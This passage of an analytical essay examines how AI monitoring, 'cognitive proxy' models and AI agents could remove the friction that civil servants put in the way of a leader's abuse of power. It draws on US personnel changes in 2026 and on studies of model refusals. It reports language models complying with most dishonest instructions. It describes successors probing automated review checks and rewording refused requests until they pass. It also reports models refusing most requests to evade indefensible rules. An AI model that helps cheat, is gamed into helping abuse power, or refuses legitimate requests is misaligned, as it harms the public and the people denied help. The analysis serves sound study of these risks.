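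Two episodes show when Brazilian officials could make a difference. In 2019 Ricardo Galvão, the head of the institute that tracks deforestation by satellite, publicly defended its figures after Bolsonaro called them false. Bolsonaro's government dismissed Galvão, but the institute kept measuring, and that November it reported the highest annual deforestation in over a decade. In 2021 a new rule required environmental inspectors to get a superior's approval for their fines, and hundreds of them protested that it had paralysed enforcement. They could do little about it, because the government wanted less enforcement and delay served that aim. Slowing the state down protects people when it acts against them, for example by auditing donors, but not when a leader wants it to stop doing its job.

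### The arithmetic of many hands

An order that needs many officials can fail even if each one is likely to obey. Suppose an order needs 20 people, each complies with probability 0.95, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If AI systems that always comply replace 15 of them, only five people can still refuse, and the chance of success rises to 77 percent. To get the same result without AI, the leader would have to cut each person's chance of refusing from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

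The figure of 0.95 does not come from any study, and the result is sensitive to it. With the AI systems, the chance of success rises from 82 to 95 percent at 0.99, and from 12 to 59 percent at 0.90. AI therefore raises the chance of success most for orders that officials dislike, which tend to be the ones that need a check.

The assumption that officials decide independently is harder to defend. People who receive an unusual order ask each other what to do. One refusal makes the next one safer, and if everybody else has complied, an official may decide that the order is all right or that resisting is pointless. Suppose the office is calm nine times out of ten, and each official then complies with probability 0.99. One time in ten, the officials are alarmed and the probability falls to 0.59. Each official's overall probability of complying is still 0.95, but the chance that all 20 comply is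 now 74 percent.

Leaders can also replace people who refuse, as Nixon did until Bork complied. If a leader can replace each refuser once, and the replacement also complies with probability 0.95, a post blocks the order only when both people refuse, which has a one in 400 chance of happening.

| How officials behave | 20 officials | 5 officials and 15 AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 36% | 77% |
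| They share the mood of the office | 74% | 86% |
| They all copy the first to decide | 95% | 95% |
| They decide independently, and the leader can replace each refuser once | 95% | 99% |

In the last two rows, AI adds little because the order would almost always succeed without it. Being able to replace officials who refuse raises the chance of success by 59 percentage points, compared with 41 points from automating three-quarters of the posts. A leader who can dismiss officials quickly has much less to gain from obedient AI than one who faces a well-protected civil service, and may not need it at all.

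The calculation also assumes that every person is indispensable. The 20 might be a director, a lawyer, a database manager and so on, each with a separate task. The auditors are more interchangeable. If one auditor in twenty refuses, her manager gives her files to the other nineteen, and the order goes ahead slightly late.

Even an official who isn't needed to carry out an order can expose it, so a leak becomes more likely as more people know about the order. Suppose a thousand auditors know about it and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist. The probability that at least one does is 63 percent. If only 50 people know, it is 5 percent. Automating the auditors' work would help a manager little with refusals, which they could get round anyway, but could make the order much easier to keep secret.

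### When officials comply

Many officials have carried out terrible orders. On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government in Germany issued a law that let it dismiss civil servants of Jewish descent and those it considered politically unreliable. Only a small minority of officials were removed, though some offices lost more, and the rest stayed in their jobs. So many people rushed to join the Nazi party that spring, civil servants prominent among them, that the party closed its membership rolls from 1 May. Many officials had never liked the republic they had been serving. Others feared for their jobs or hoped to get a dismissed colleague's post. The measures also came as formally valid laws, which officials had been trained to apply.

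Even a small purge can make an order much more likely to succeed. Suppose that 18 of the 20 officials in the calculation comply with probability 0.99 and two doubters with probability 0.59. The average is 0.95 again, and the order has a 29 percent chance of success. If the leader identifies the doubters and replaces them with two officials like the other 18, the chance rises to 82 percent. The calculation leaves out the effect on the remaining officials of seeing what happens to doubters.

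Officials in democracies have complied too. When Franklin Roosevelt's government removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942, the Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of where they lived. The bureau had a strong professional culture and a legal duty to keep individual answers confidential, but its staff could regard block counts as consistent with that duty. Its director apologised in 2000. Expertise and respect for rules can lead officials to refuse an order, but can also make them efficient at carrying out one they have been told is lawful.

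Given this record, 0.95 may seem too low for orders that come with a legal justification, and too high for a request to punish the president's enemies that comes without one. Walters was given no such justification, and his superior backed him.

### American job protections in late 2026

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that made about 8,000 US federal officials easier to replace by moving them into a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, whose members the government can dismiss at will. According to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026), the government previously had about 4,000 political appointees who could be dismissed this way, in a workforce of about two million. The order tripled that number but covers only about 0.4 percent of the workforce. The government's personnel office had originally expected to move about 50,000 positions.

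These officials keep their career status, and the White House says agencies will not consider political affiliation in removals. But an agency can now dismiss them for poor performance, misconduct or "subversion of Presidential directives" without the usual procedure, and they can't appeal. Defense One (2026) reports that their whistleblower complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of an outside office, so an official would have to report an illegal order to a lawyer who works for the people who gave it.

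Many of the 8,000 manage other people, so the order's effects extend beyond them. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counted over 4,800 positions in 54 agencies in the order's 229-page list (several people can hold the same position). They include directors and supervisors, as well as lawyers, budget and procurement staff, personnel managers and, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, epidemiologists. The White House budget office had 137 listed positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 in a workforce of over 74,000. Bednar concludes that control over managers makes it easier to control the daily work of everyone below them. In the tax example, the auditors might keep their tenure while the person who assigns their files loses it.

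He expects further transfers, and thinks the government began with senior staff because their transfers are the easiest to defend in court. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reported in August that agencies were already advertising other posts as at-will or planned for Schedule Policy/Career. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) described that department's wider search for employees to reclassify. The administration has also hired political appointees under another new category, Schedule G (Newhouse, 2026, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*). Unions and advocacy groups are challenging Schedule Policy/Career in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists one such case, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, filed on Trump's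 first day back in office, as ongoing.

The Supreme Court has strengthened the president's control at the top of the executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held by six votes to three that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. The central bank is an exception. On the same day, the court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, though *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that ruling narrow.

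In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal. The administration claims that Congress may not protect at least some of them, and has dismissed career staff by citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. One of them was Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for almost ten years and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump regards as an enemy. In October 2026 Judge Furman (2026) ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that her dismissal broke the 1978 law. He held that Article II did not excuse it, since the Supreme Court had for nearly two centuries let Congress restrict the removal of such officers. In an earlier ruling, quoted by SDNY Blog, he had remarked that Congress did not consider Article II removals of career civil servants in 1978 "because they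 were not a thing". According to Lawfare, another district judge, Michael Nachmanoff, found that protecting such an official clearly does not prevent the president from doing his constitutional duty.

Higher courts may disagree. In June, a federal appeals court took the rare step of agreeing to have all its judges hear a challenge to Article II dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The case concerns two immigration judges, who belong to the Justice Department rather than the independent judiciary. In early December, a district judge allowed another immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

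A victory in court can come too late to stop an order. Furman ruled fifteen months after Comey's dismissal. Because Comey had apparently taken another job in the meantime, he gave her nominal reinstatement and back pay for the first five months. A tax official who refused to process the donor list and won her case after the same delay would recover lost wages, but her replacement would have had more than a year to run the audits.

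## What happens when AI does officials' work

A leader whose auditors won't cooperate can look for more willing people or use AI in one of three ways. The leader could use software to monitor the auditors so closely that they dare not protect anyone. The leader could also use it to show auditors what the leader would want in each case, so that they no longer decide for themselves. Or the leader could replace the auditors with AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Each method removes a different obstacle, and a government could combine them.

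### Watching officials

If a tax authority rechecks one closed file in fifty, an auditor who wrongly closes ten files has an 82 percent chance of escaping notice. If software reads every closed file and detects 60 percent of the wrongly closed ones, her chance falls to about one in 10,000.

The software would also flag honest auditors. Suppose the auditors close 30,000 files, 300 of them to protect donors, and the software flags 180 of those 300 but also 5 percent of the honest closures. It would then flag 1,485 honest closures, and only 11 percent of its warnings would be right. A leader who wants to punish only the disobedient would still need people to review all 1,665 flagged files, though one willing to punish the innocent could skip the review.

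Monitoring stops officials from quietly resisting at work, for example by starting with the weakest files or sending the donor list to a newspaper from an office computer. An auditor can still refuse openly, resign or meet a journalist in a café. Working to rule also remains partly effective, because the software will find little to report about someone who follows every procedure. But an official who can no longer resist quietly must obey or refuse openly, so her job protection matters more. Monitoring also shows the leader whom to replace. In the earlier example of 20 officials, replacing two doubters raised an order's chance of success from 29 to 82 percent, but only if the leader knew who they were.

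The best-known attempt to use AI on American officials came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk unofficially led early in Trump's second term. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes two episodes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture on AI and presidential power. In January 2025 the administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and DOGE used Llama 2, a Meta AI model, to classify the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could look for disloyalty in every email, memo and chat message. The government runs its email centrally, and its employees have few privacy rights in what they write at work.

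Rozenshtein was less certain about the facts when another law professor, Jack Goldsmith, interviewed him. In the transcript Goldsmith published, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein said that he was relying on press reports. He understood that DOGE had fed the emails through the model or had been preparing to, but he did not know how far DOGE had gotten. Neither account contains evidence that DOGE scored anyone's loyalty.

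Outsiders have had trouble finding out what DOGE did with government data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, spent 18 months investigating. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), four agencies gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it at all. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) reports that the auditors could not establish how many systems DOGE had been able to enter, and that two agencies disputed their right to investigate. The audit concerned data security rather than AI, but an agency that can withhold its access records from Congress's auditors could presumably also withhold records of how it monitors its staff.

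AI may also affect who becomes an official. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes advice from the US Office of Personnel Management that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the stricter risk controls that apply to some other uses. The advice is unrelated to politics, but a leader who wanted to filter applicants by loyalty could hide the filter in such a tool, and lighter controls would make it harder to find.

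### Telling officials what the leader would want

Rozenshtein's lecture lists five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four expand what a president can do. AI-driven attacks could justify emergency powers, automated systems could enforce every law against everyone, the government could flood the public with tailored messages, and secrecy could hide national-security systems that are already hard to understand. The fifth concerns control over the government's own staff, since AI could act as a "cognitive proxy" for the president in every office of the executive branch.

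A government would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Officials would then submit their memos and draft rules to the model, which would compare them with what the president would probably want. From time to time, White House staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the president's reactions to correct it. In the interview with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein calls this model an oracle that officials must consult before adopting any policy.

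Such a system would address a shortage of presidential attention. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious presidents can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, and leave the rest to officials who may not know what the president wants or may prefer not to know. The department head who read "irregular" accounts narrowly could claim she had done her best with a vague instruction. If she had the oracle, she would learn in seconds that the leader meant all forty thousand donors, and she could no longer make that claim.

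A cognitive proxy therefore removes the friction that arises when officials misread vague orders, whether honestly or on purpose. It doesn't do the audits, and the department head can still refuse. It could even create evidence against the leader, because if the system keeps a log, the log might contain a plain statement that the president would want to audit the opposition's donors, which a careful leader would avoid putting in writing.

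Goldsmith doubts that a model could predict a president so well. He cites a US strike in September 2025 on a boat from Venezuela, which the military attacked a second time. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein thinks Trump would have ordered it himself, provided it caused him no trouble. The president's own account differs from the guess of someone who studies him, so it is hard to say what a model should have predicted.

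Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable, and says AI would help least in such prominent cases, because the president's closest aides already attend to them. For his argument to hold, the model only has to be a better agent than the distant career official who now decides. That is a much lower standard than perfection, and a model could probably meet it on routine questions that a president has said a lot about.

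The reply works less well for questions the president has never considered. Rozenshtein suggests that AI would let the president have an "opinion" on wetland permits and organic food labels. But if the president has no view on organic labels, the model can't predict one and has to construct it from related statements. The result then depends heavily on who chose the training data and the decisions shown to the president. The principal-agent problem would remain, but with a handful of staff instead of thousands of officials, and each would have far more influence than an auditor ever had.

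Goldsmith also points out that officials learn things by arguing with each other, including facts the president didn't know. A sensible president might therefore prefer a model trained on a trusted defence secretary to one trained on the president. Rozenshtein accepts this, and both think such a model would still strengthen presidential control.

Goldsmith is "very skeptical" that the US government is competent enough to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein agrees that the full version is out of reach in that time, but thinks the government could easily build a model that scores every asylum application. A president could then set the threshold so that almost nobody qualified, or almost everybody did. Rozenshtein adds that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would be a very important change.

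DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" is the documented use closest to this route. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes a plan to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. No leader could read that many rules, but the tool was supposed to apply a general preference for less regulation to each one. Schneier and Sanders also report that DOGE's efforts had produced few successful automations and little savings, so the plan is better evidence of the administration's aims for AI than of its results.

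### Replacing officials with AI agents

If AI agents do the work themselves, the leader no longer has to monitor or instruct the auditors. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, published by both Lawfare and the Institute for Law and AI, predicts that AI staff would resist less than human officials because by default they would have none of the legal protection, fear of prosecution or moral commitments that help humans refuse. It also predicts that developers will optimise AI agents for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

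AI staff would also leak less. The agenda lists scandals that an employee or officer exposed, including the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Government AI systems will have to keep secrets, so by default they won't report abuses to anyone. The scholars worry that officials would notice this and give AI the most controversial jobs.

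AI would also reduce the number of people who see the work. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, the US military's system for analysing video and images, which now lets 20 people do what used to take 2,000. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, the probability of a leak falls from 86 percent to 2 percent. But the people who remain are not a random selection. An automated agency still needs systems administrators, as Snowden had been. They can often see more of its work than any single auditor could.

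Both predictions concern what developers will build if nobody requires otherwise. The same agenda includes the question of whether developers could design government AI to report abuses to Congress automatically. Experimenters can also test whether existing models follow illegal orders.

In the interview, Rozenshtein guesses that perhaps 99 percent of the executive branch's decisions, by number, are rulings on individual cases, such as benefit claims, import fees and tax assessments. This work is repetitive and mostly involves reading documents, so AI agents could take over much of it. He expects courts will still want a human to appear for the government. The people who approve, run and defend the system would also remain.

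In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could rule that claimants had committed fraud and penalize them without any employee reading the file. It compared the earnings that claimants had reported with their employers' figures, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two didn't match. It could treat a late reply, or none, as grounds for a finding of fraud, then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

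The state later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. A larger review found an error rate of about 85 percent when the system decided alone and 44 percent when an employee took some part. Employees evidently caught many mistakes but also let many through.

The MiDAS case shows that a state can use software to punish tens of thousands of people, mostly without cause, for almost two years. An employee who had to sign a hundred absurd fraud findings a week might well have complained, as staff in Australia did about a similar scheme called Robodebt. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was far cruder than current AI, so its error rate is weak evidence of how accurate an AI agent would be today. There is also no evidence that Michigan's leaders wanted to accuse innocent people.

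### How much work AI does in American agencies

The US government's use of AI is growing quickly from a small base. Federal agencies must report their uses of AI each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of them, 1,818, were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, 54 percent of that department's list, and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 percent of its list.

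Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the list for Brookings, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflects both more use of AI and more reporting of it, and she also singled out NASA. NASA went from fewer than 20 uses to 425. The list is also incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form and does not require the Department of Defense to report to the list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on military AI, gives that department's own count as 378.

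These totals don't show how many decisions AI makes, because a chatbot that drafts emails and a system that rules on thousands of claims each count as one use. Reports from individual agencies give a better idea. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, already has nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously, according to its chief information officer (Konkel 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves each person about two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week.

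Staff cuts may remove people from decisions as much as improvements in AI do. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, told an October 2026 conference that his department no longer had the resources to keep a person involved. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back. He also wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run alone only on networks with good risk management and continuous monitoring. Another speaker, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans involved. Rojas spoke for one department's IT staff and does not appear to have an interest in concentrating power. But if budget cuts remove the person who would have read a file, they also remove that person's power to object, whatever the reason for the cuts.

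As of late 2026, the federal government is far from being staffed by AI agents. No published figure gives the share of federal decisions that AI makes without a person, and most of the uses agencies describe publicly help employees rather than replace them.

### A model of inherited checks

A government that automates carefully may still leave its successor a dangerous tool. Officials usually want proof that an AI's decisions comply with the law before they rely on it, so they add automatic checks. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, examines what happens when a leader with worse intentions inherits those checks and learns to get past them.

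In Peterson's model, every proposed action either passes the check or is flagged, and a flag leads to delay, revision or rejection. Suppose a new leader's staff propose to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition, and the system flags the proposal. They try "taxpayers with large political donations" and get another flag. After many more attempts, they arrive at a rule that selects people by small regular transfers, certain deductions and postcodes. This rule mentions no party and passes, but it still catches mostly opposition donors. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and failing the *alignment surface*. The term refers to the practical limits of a review process, not the alignment of AI with human values.

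Human reviewers could also approve the final version, but they would remember the earlier ones, and each new attempt would give them another reason to tell others. With software, the leader can try again with little effort and in private. If each version has a 1 percent chance of passing and doing the intended harm, and half of such versions survive long enough to matter, then ten attempts give the leader a 5 percent chance of success, and a hundred give 39 percent.

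Peterson summarises an administration with three quantities:

- Scale, *x*, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review.
- Codification, *s*, is the degree to which the checks are standardised, recorded and repeatable, from 0 to 1.
- Safeguards, *r*, are the arrangements that make repeated attempts harder or less useful.

The safeguards include limits on how many versions political leaders can submit, separation between the people who test a policy and the people who put it into effect, and quick ways to challenge and reverse a decision. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that an autocratic successor finds at least one damaging action that passes and lasts is

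p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*))

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability without any standardised AI review, and η measures how much such review adds to it. Better safeguards lower both. Scale and codification are multiplied together because a successor needs both many places to try things and answers consistent enough to learn from.

Peterson doesn't estimate μ₀ or η for any government, so this example uses illustrative values of 0.05 for μ₀ and 1 for η. With no AI review, the successor has about a 5 percent chance. If a fifth of decisions go through the system and the checks are loosely standardised (*x* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.4), the chance is about 12 percent. If *x* and *s* are both 0.8, it is about 50 percent. Between these last two cases, scale grows fourfold and codification doubles, so the AI review term in the formula grows eightfold, from 0.08 to 0.64.

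The formula also gives a limit on scale. If a country will tolerate a probability of at most p̄, the critical scale is

*x*crit = (−ln(1 − p̄) − μ₀) / (η*s*)

or zero if μ₀ alone already exceeds the limit. For a tolerance of 25 percent, a government with codification of 0.4 can put 59 percent of its decisions through the system. With codification of 0.8 it has to stop at 30 percent.

Safeguards make more difference in a larger system. If better safeguards halve η and leave μ₀ unchanged, the successor's chance falls from 50 to 31 percent in the large system, but only from 12 to 9 percent in the small one. Governments can buy software faster than they can create independent reviewers and legal remedies, and Peterson expects safeguards to lag behind.

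### Why stricter checks can become dangerous

The formula leaves out a benefit of codification, which is that standard rules and complete records make open lawbreaking easier to spot. If a leader directly ordered audits of the opposition, a court or parliamentary committee could use the records to trace the order. Peterson therefore adds a second path to democratic failure, in which the successor breaks the law openly and gets away with it. More codification makes this less likely, but with diminishing returns, because the first records already expose the crudest abuses.

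Suppose open abuse has a 50 percent chance of success without any codification, and that the chance falls steeply at first and then more slowly. (Technically it is 0.5 × exp(−4*s*), a form that Peterson uses with numbers chosen here only for illustration.) With 80 percent of decisions in the system and the same μ₀ and η as before, the results are:

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Getting past the checks succeeds | At least one succeeds |
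|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 1% | 57% | 58% |

Total risk falls until codification reaches about 0.27 and then rises. At full codification, open abuse is almost impossible, but the checks are so predictable that a patient successor can learn them, and the country is worse off than with no codification. The danger is much milder in a small system, where AI reviews only 20 percent of decisions. There, the risk falls to 19 percent at a codification of 0.59 and rises only to 23 percent at full codification.

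A government might try to keep codification at the safest level, but giving AI a large share of the work pushes it past that level. Suppose an agency's staff can personally review cases equal to 5 percent of its workload. They can review one in four of the AI's cases if it handles a fifth of the workload, but only one in sixteen if it handles four-fifths. The agency then has to codify more, settling more of the doubtful cases by fixed rules. Budget pressure such as Rojas describes has the same effect because it leaves fewer staff to review cases.

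The pressure may also do lasting damage. Peterson shows that if an emergency leads a government to automate heavily, a later democratic government may undo some of the automation but find the rest too expensive to reverse. That can leave the risk higher than the later government would have chosen from the start.

In an extension of the model, he separates auditability, which helps outsiders see what happened, from standardisation, which helps insiders predict what will pass. Auditability only lowers the risk and standardisation only raises it, so he isn't arguing against records, but reforms usually bring both. An agency could keep full logs for courts and auditors while preventing political staff from testing hundreds of drafts against the system.

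The model's conclusions depend on several assumptions for which Peterson offers no data:

- He assumes that standardisation makes the checks easier to exploit without removing much legal ambiguity. If clearer rules close loopholes faster than they reveal them, the danger shrinks or disappears, as he acknowledges.
- He treats openings in different parts of the government as independent. If every agency buys the same checking software, a successor who fails in one office will probably fail in all of them. One who succeeds can repeat the trick everywhere.
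- The checks stay as they were when the successor took over. A leader who appoints the people in charge of them might simply order a rewrite, which would be quicker than a hundred attempts but easier to notice.

Researchers could test Peterson's prediction that, after a change of government, heavily automated agencies with standardised checks will take more actions that pass every procedure but still cause a public dispute. He expects a weaker effect where AI only gives advice, or where political staff can't see why a proposal failed. Until someone collects such data, the model is best read as a reason to worry about who can query the checks, and its percentages are not reliable forecasts for any country.

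### The friction that AI brings

A sceptic could object that AI creates plenty of friction of its own. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports an inspector general's finding that the Small Business Administration still needs a board to govern AI and a strategy for generative AI. According to Will, the Library of Congress gets more proposals for AI experiments than it can support and has had to create a role for people who do the operational work. GAO found workforce problems in the military office responsible for the safe use of AI. Agencies also have to buy the systems, connect them to old databases and train people to use them.

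All this slows adoption and gives good reason to doubt that any government could automate forty thousand politically motivated audits next month. But much of the delay comes at the start. Once a tax authority has connected its AI to the taxpayer register for ordinary audits, it doesn't have to do so again to audit the donors.

Technical problems also hinder a leader's orders whatever their purpose, whereas officials can resist selectively. A database crash delays pension payments as well as politically motivated audits. A government that kept bad software to protect political freedom would provide every lawful service less well, and would lose that protection as soon as the software improved.

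Errors do very little to protect the targets. In Michigan, the people whom the system wrongly accused suffered for its mistakes, at least until lawsuits and reviews addressed them. An audit that finds nothing can still serve a leader who wants to frighten donors, because the donor has spent months worrying and has to pay an accountant. Errors restrain a leader mainly when they harm supporters or are so numerous that the public notices.

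The staff who run the systems are a more serious obstacle, because they can refuse for the same reasons as any other official. If the AI that replaced 15 of the 20 officials in the earlier calculation needs three specialists to keep it running, eight people can still refuse, and the order's chance of success falls from 77 percent to 66. The leader still gains a great deal, but less than one would expect from the number of jobs lost. Each specialist is also harder to replace than an auditor. Some may work for the company that sold the system rather than the government, in which case the leader can't dismiss them and has to deal with their employer.

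## Whether the AI or its supplier would refuse

In the earlier calculation, AI systems always complied, so replacing 15 of the 20 officials with them raised an order's chance of success from 36 to 77 percent. Real models refuse some requests, and the companies that sell them set conditions on their use. If the model or its supplier refused often enough, a leader would gain much less from automation.

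### Cheating on request

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and AI systems responded to the same dishonest instructions. The 13 experiments used two tasks. In the first, participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

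Of the participants who reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a simple machine. About 75 percent were honest when they had to tell it which number to report for each roll, about half when they only chose its training data, and about 15 percent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. A minister who would never sign a list of opposition donors might similarly turn up a setting for "political finance risk" and let the system find them. Automation could therefore lead to more improper orders, as well as making each one more likely to succeed.

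In later experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions for a person or a language model. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the study, reports that human agents complied with 42 percent of fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 93 percent. In a second task, on tax, participants had to declare money they had earned, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 percent of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 61 percent. In a further die-roll test, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 percent.

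The researchers then tried three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting in this particular task is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message reduced cheating the most in both tasks, but usually did not eliminate it. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it got, while the warnings had less effect on the three newer models.

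A tax authority could use this finding by having its software add a ban on political selection to every instruction its staff give the AI. Such a ban was the most effective safeguard in the experiments, but it is also one of the easiest for a government to remove. The people who run the software decide what it adds, so a leader who controls the authority could have the ban deleted.

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues show that a model can be much more compliant than people when both get the same instructions and neither faces a serious penalty. Newer models have superseded all four that they tested, so 93 percent is not an estimate for current AI. The human agents were strangers who risked a small bonus rather than a career, so 42 percent is not an estimate for civil servants either.

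Even a model that sometimes refuses may be a weak check. Suppose the AI in the earlier calculation complies with probability 0.93. If its 15 copies decided independently, the order's chance of success would fall from 77 to 26 percent, lower than with 20 human officials. But copies of one model tend to respond to the same instruction in the same way. If all 15 comply or refuse together, the chance is 72 percent. As with the automatic checks in Peterson's model, the leader's staff can reword a refused instruction and try again. If they have three tries, and each independently works with probability 0.93, the chance returns to 77 percent.

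### Asking for help to gain power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of those in which the user wanted someone else to lose power, and 23.6 percent of power grabs, in which the user wanted to take power from someone else. The refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models.

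The models refused more often when more people stood to lose. They refused to help with 13.8 percent of power grabs against an individual and 41.3 percent of those against a whole society, though they still helped with most of the latter. They also refused requests set in government more often than average.

Refusals also depended on who was asking. Across all requests combined, the models refused users who already held a lot of power slightly more often, but the effect was too weak to detect in any single type of request. The models were more willing to help foreigners take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from foreigners, and this was equally true of American and Chinese models. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This could hinder a government in which AI agents pass orders to each other, unless someone tells the agents to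 pose as human.

Refusal rates for the power-shifting requests also varied widely between models, from 1 percent to 35 percent. A leader who wants an obedient system will care less about the average than about finding the model that refuses least.

None of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful means, and the models might have refused more often if any had. But the experiment recorded only the first answer to each request, and a persistent user might get a model to comply after it first refuses. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary test on eight models suggested that reasoning makes them refuse less often.

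### Refusals that help the authorities

A model that often refuses requests can still serve a ruler by refusing to help people evade unjust rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help with evading rules. Apart from a control group of fair rules, all were rules that a reasonable person would immediately see as indefensible, at least in the user's case. Some came from a body that had no right to make them, some were unjust or absurd, and some were being applied unfairly. In one case, a journalist under an authoritarian government wanted to get around the censors. One model gave practical advice, and another refused.

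Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 percent of requests to evade indefensible rules. Refusals include answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but did not help with the request. The refusal rate was still 59.6 percent without the requests that called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. The models helped slightly more often when the authority was illegitimate, but still only a third of the time.

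In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined anyway, though the AI that graded the answers tended to overcount such discussions. Models that were more willing to help did not necessarily show better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests to evade indefensible rules, but also with a third of the requests to evade fair ones.

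The two studies' refusal rates aren't directly comparable. Martorell and colleagues did not count partial help as a refusal, whereas Pattison and colleagues counted a response as help only if it gave advice the user could act on. All of Pattison and colleagues' requests also involved breaking a rule. But the findings suggest how a model could favour the state. It could refuse to tell a donor how to hide a donation from a politically motivated audit, because the request plainly involves breaking a rule, yet agree to review a batch of tax files for an official, because nothing in that request looks wrong.

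Governments can also make their aims sound acceptable. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) described governments restricting people's rights and asked eleven models whether they approved. The models accepted restrictions more readily during a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in normal times. Their approval also rose substantially when a system prompt told them to be "a staunch defender of government authority". These models are now old, and approving of a restriction is different from enforcing one. Still, any government that runs its own AI can write such a prompt, and many can declare an emergency.

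### What developers tell their models

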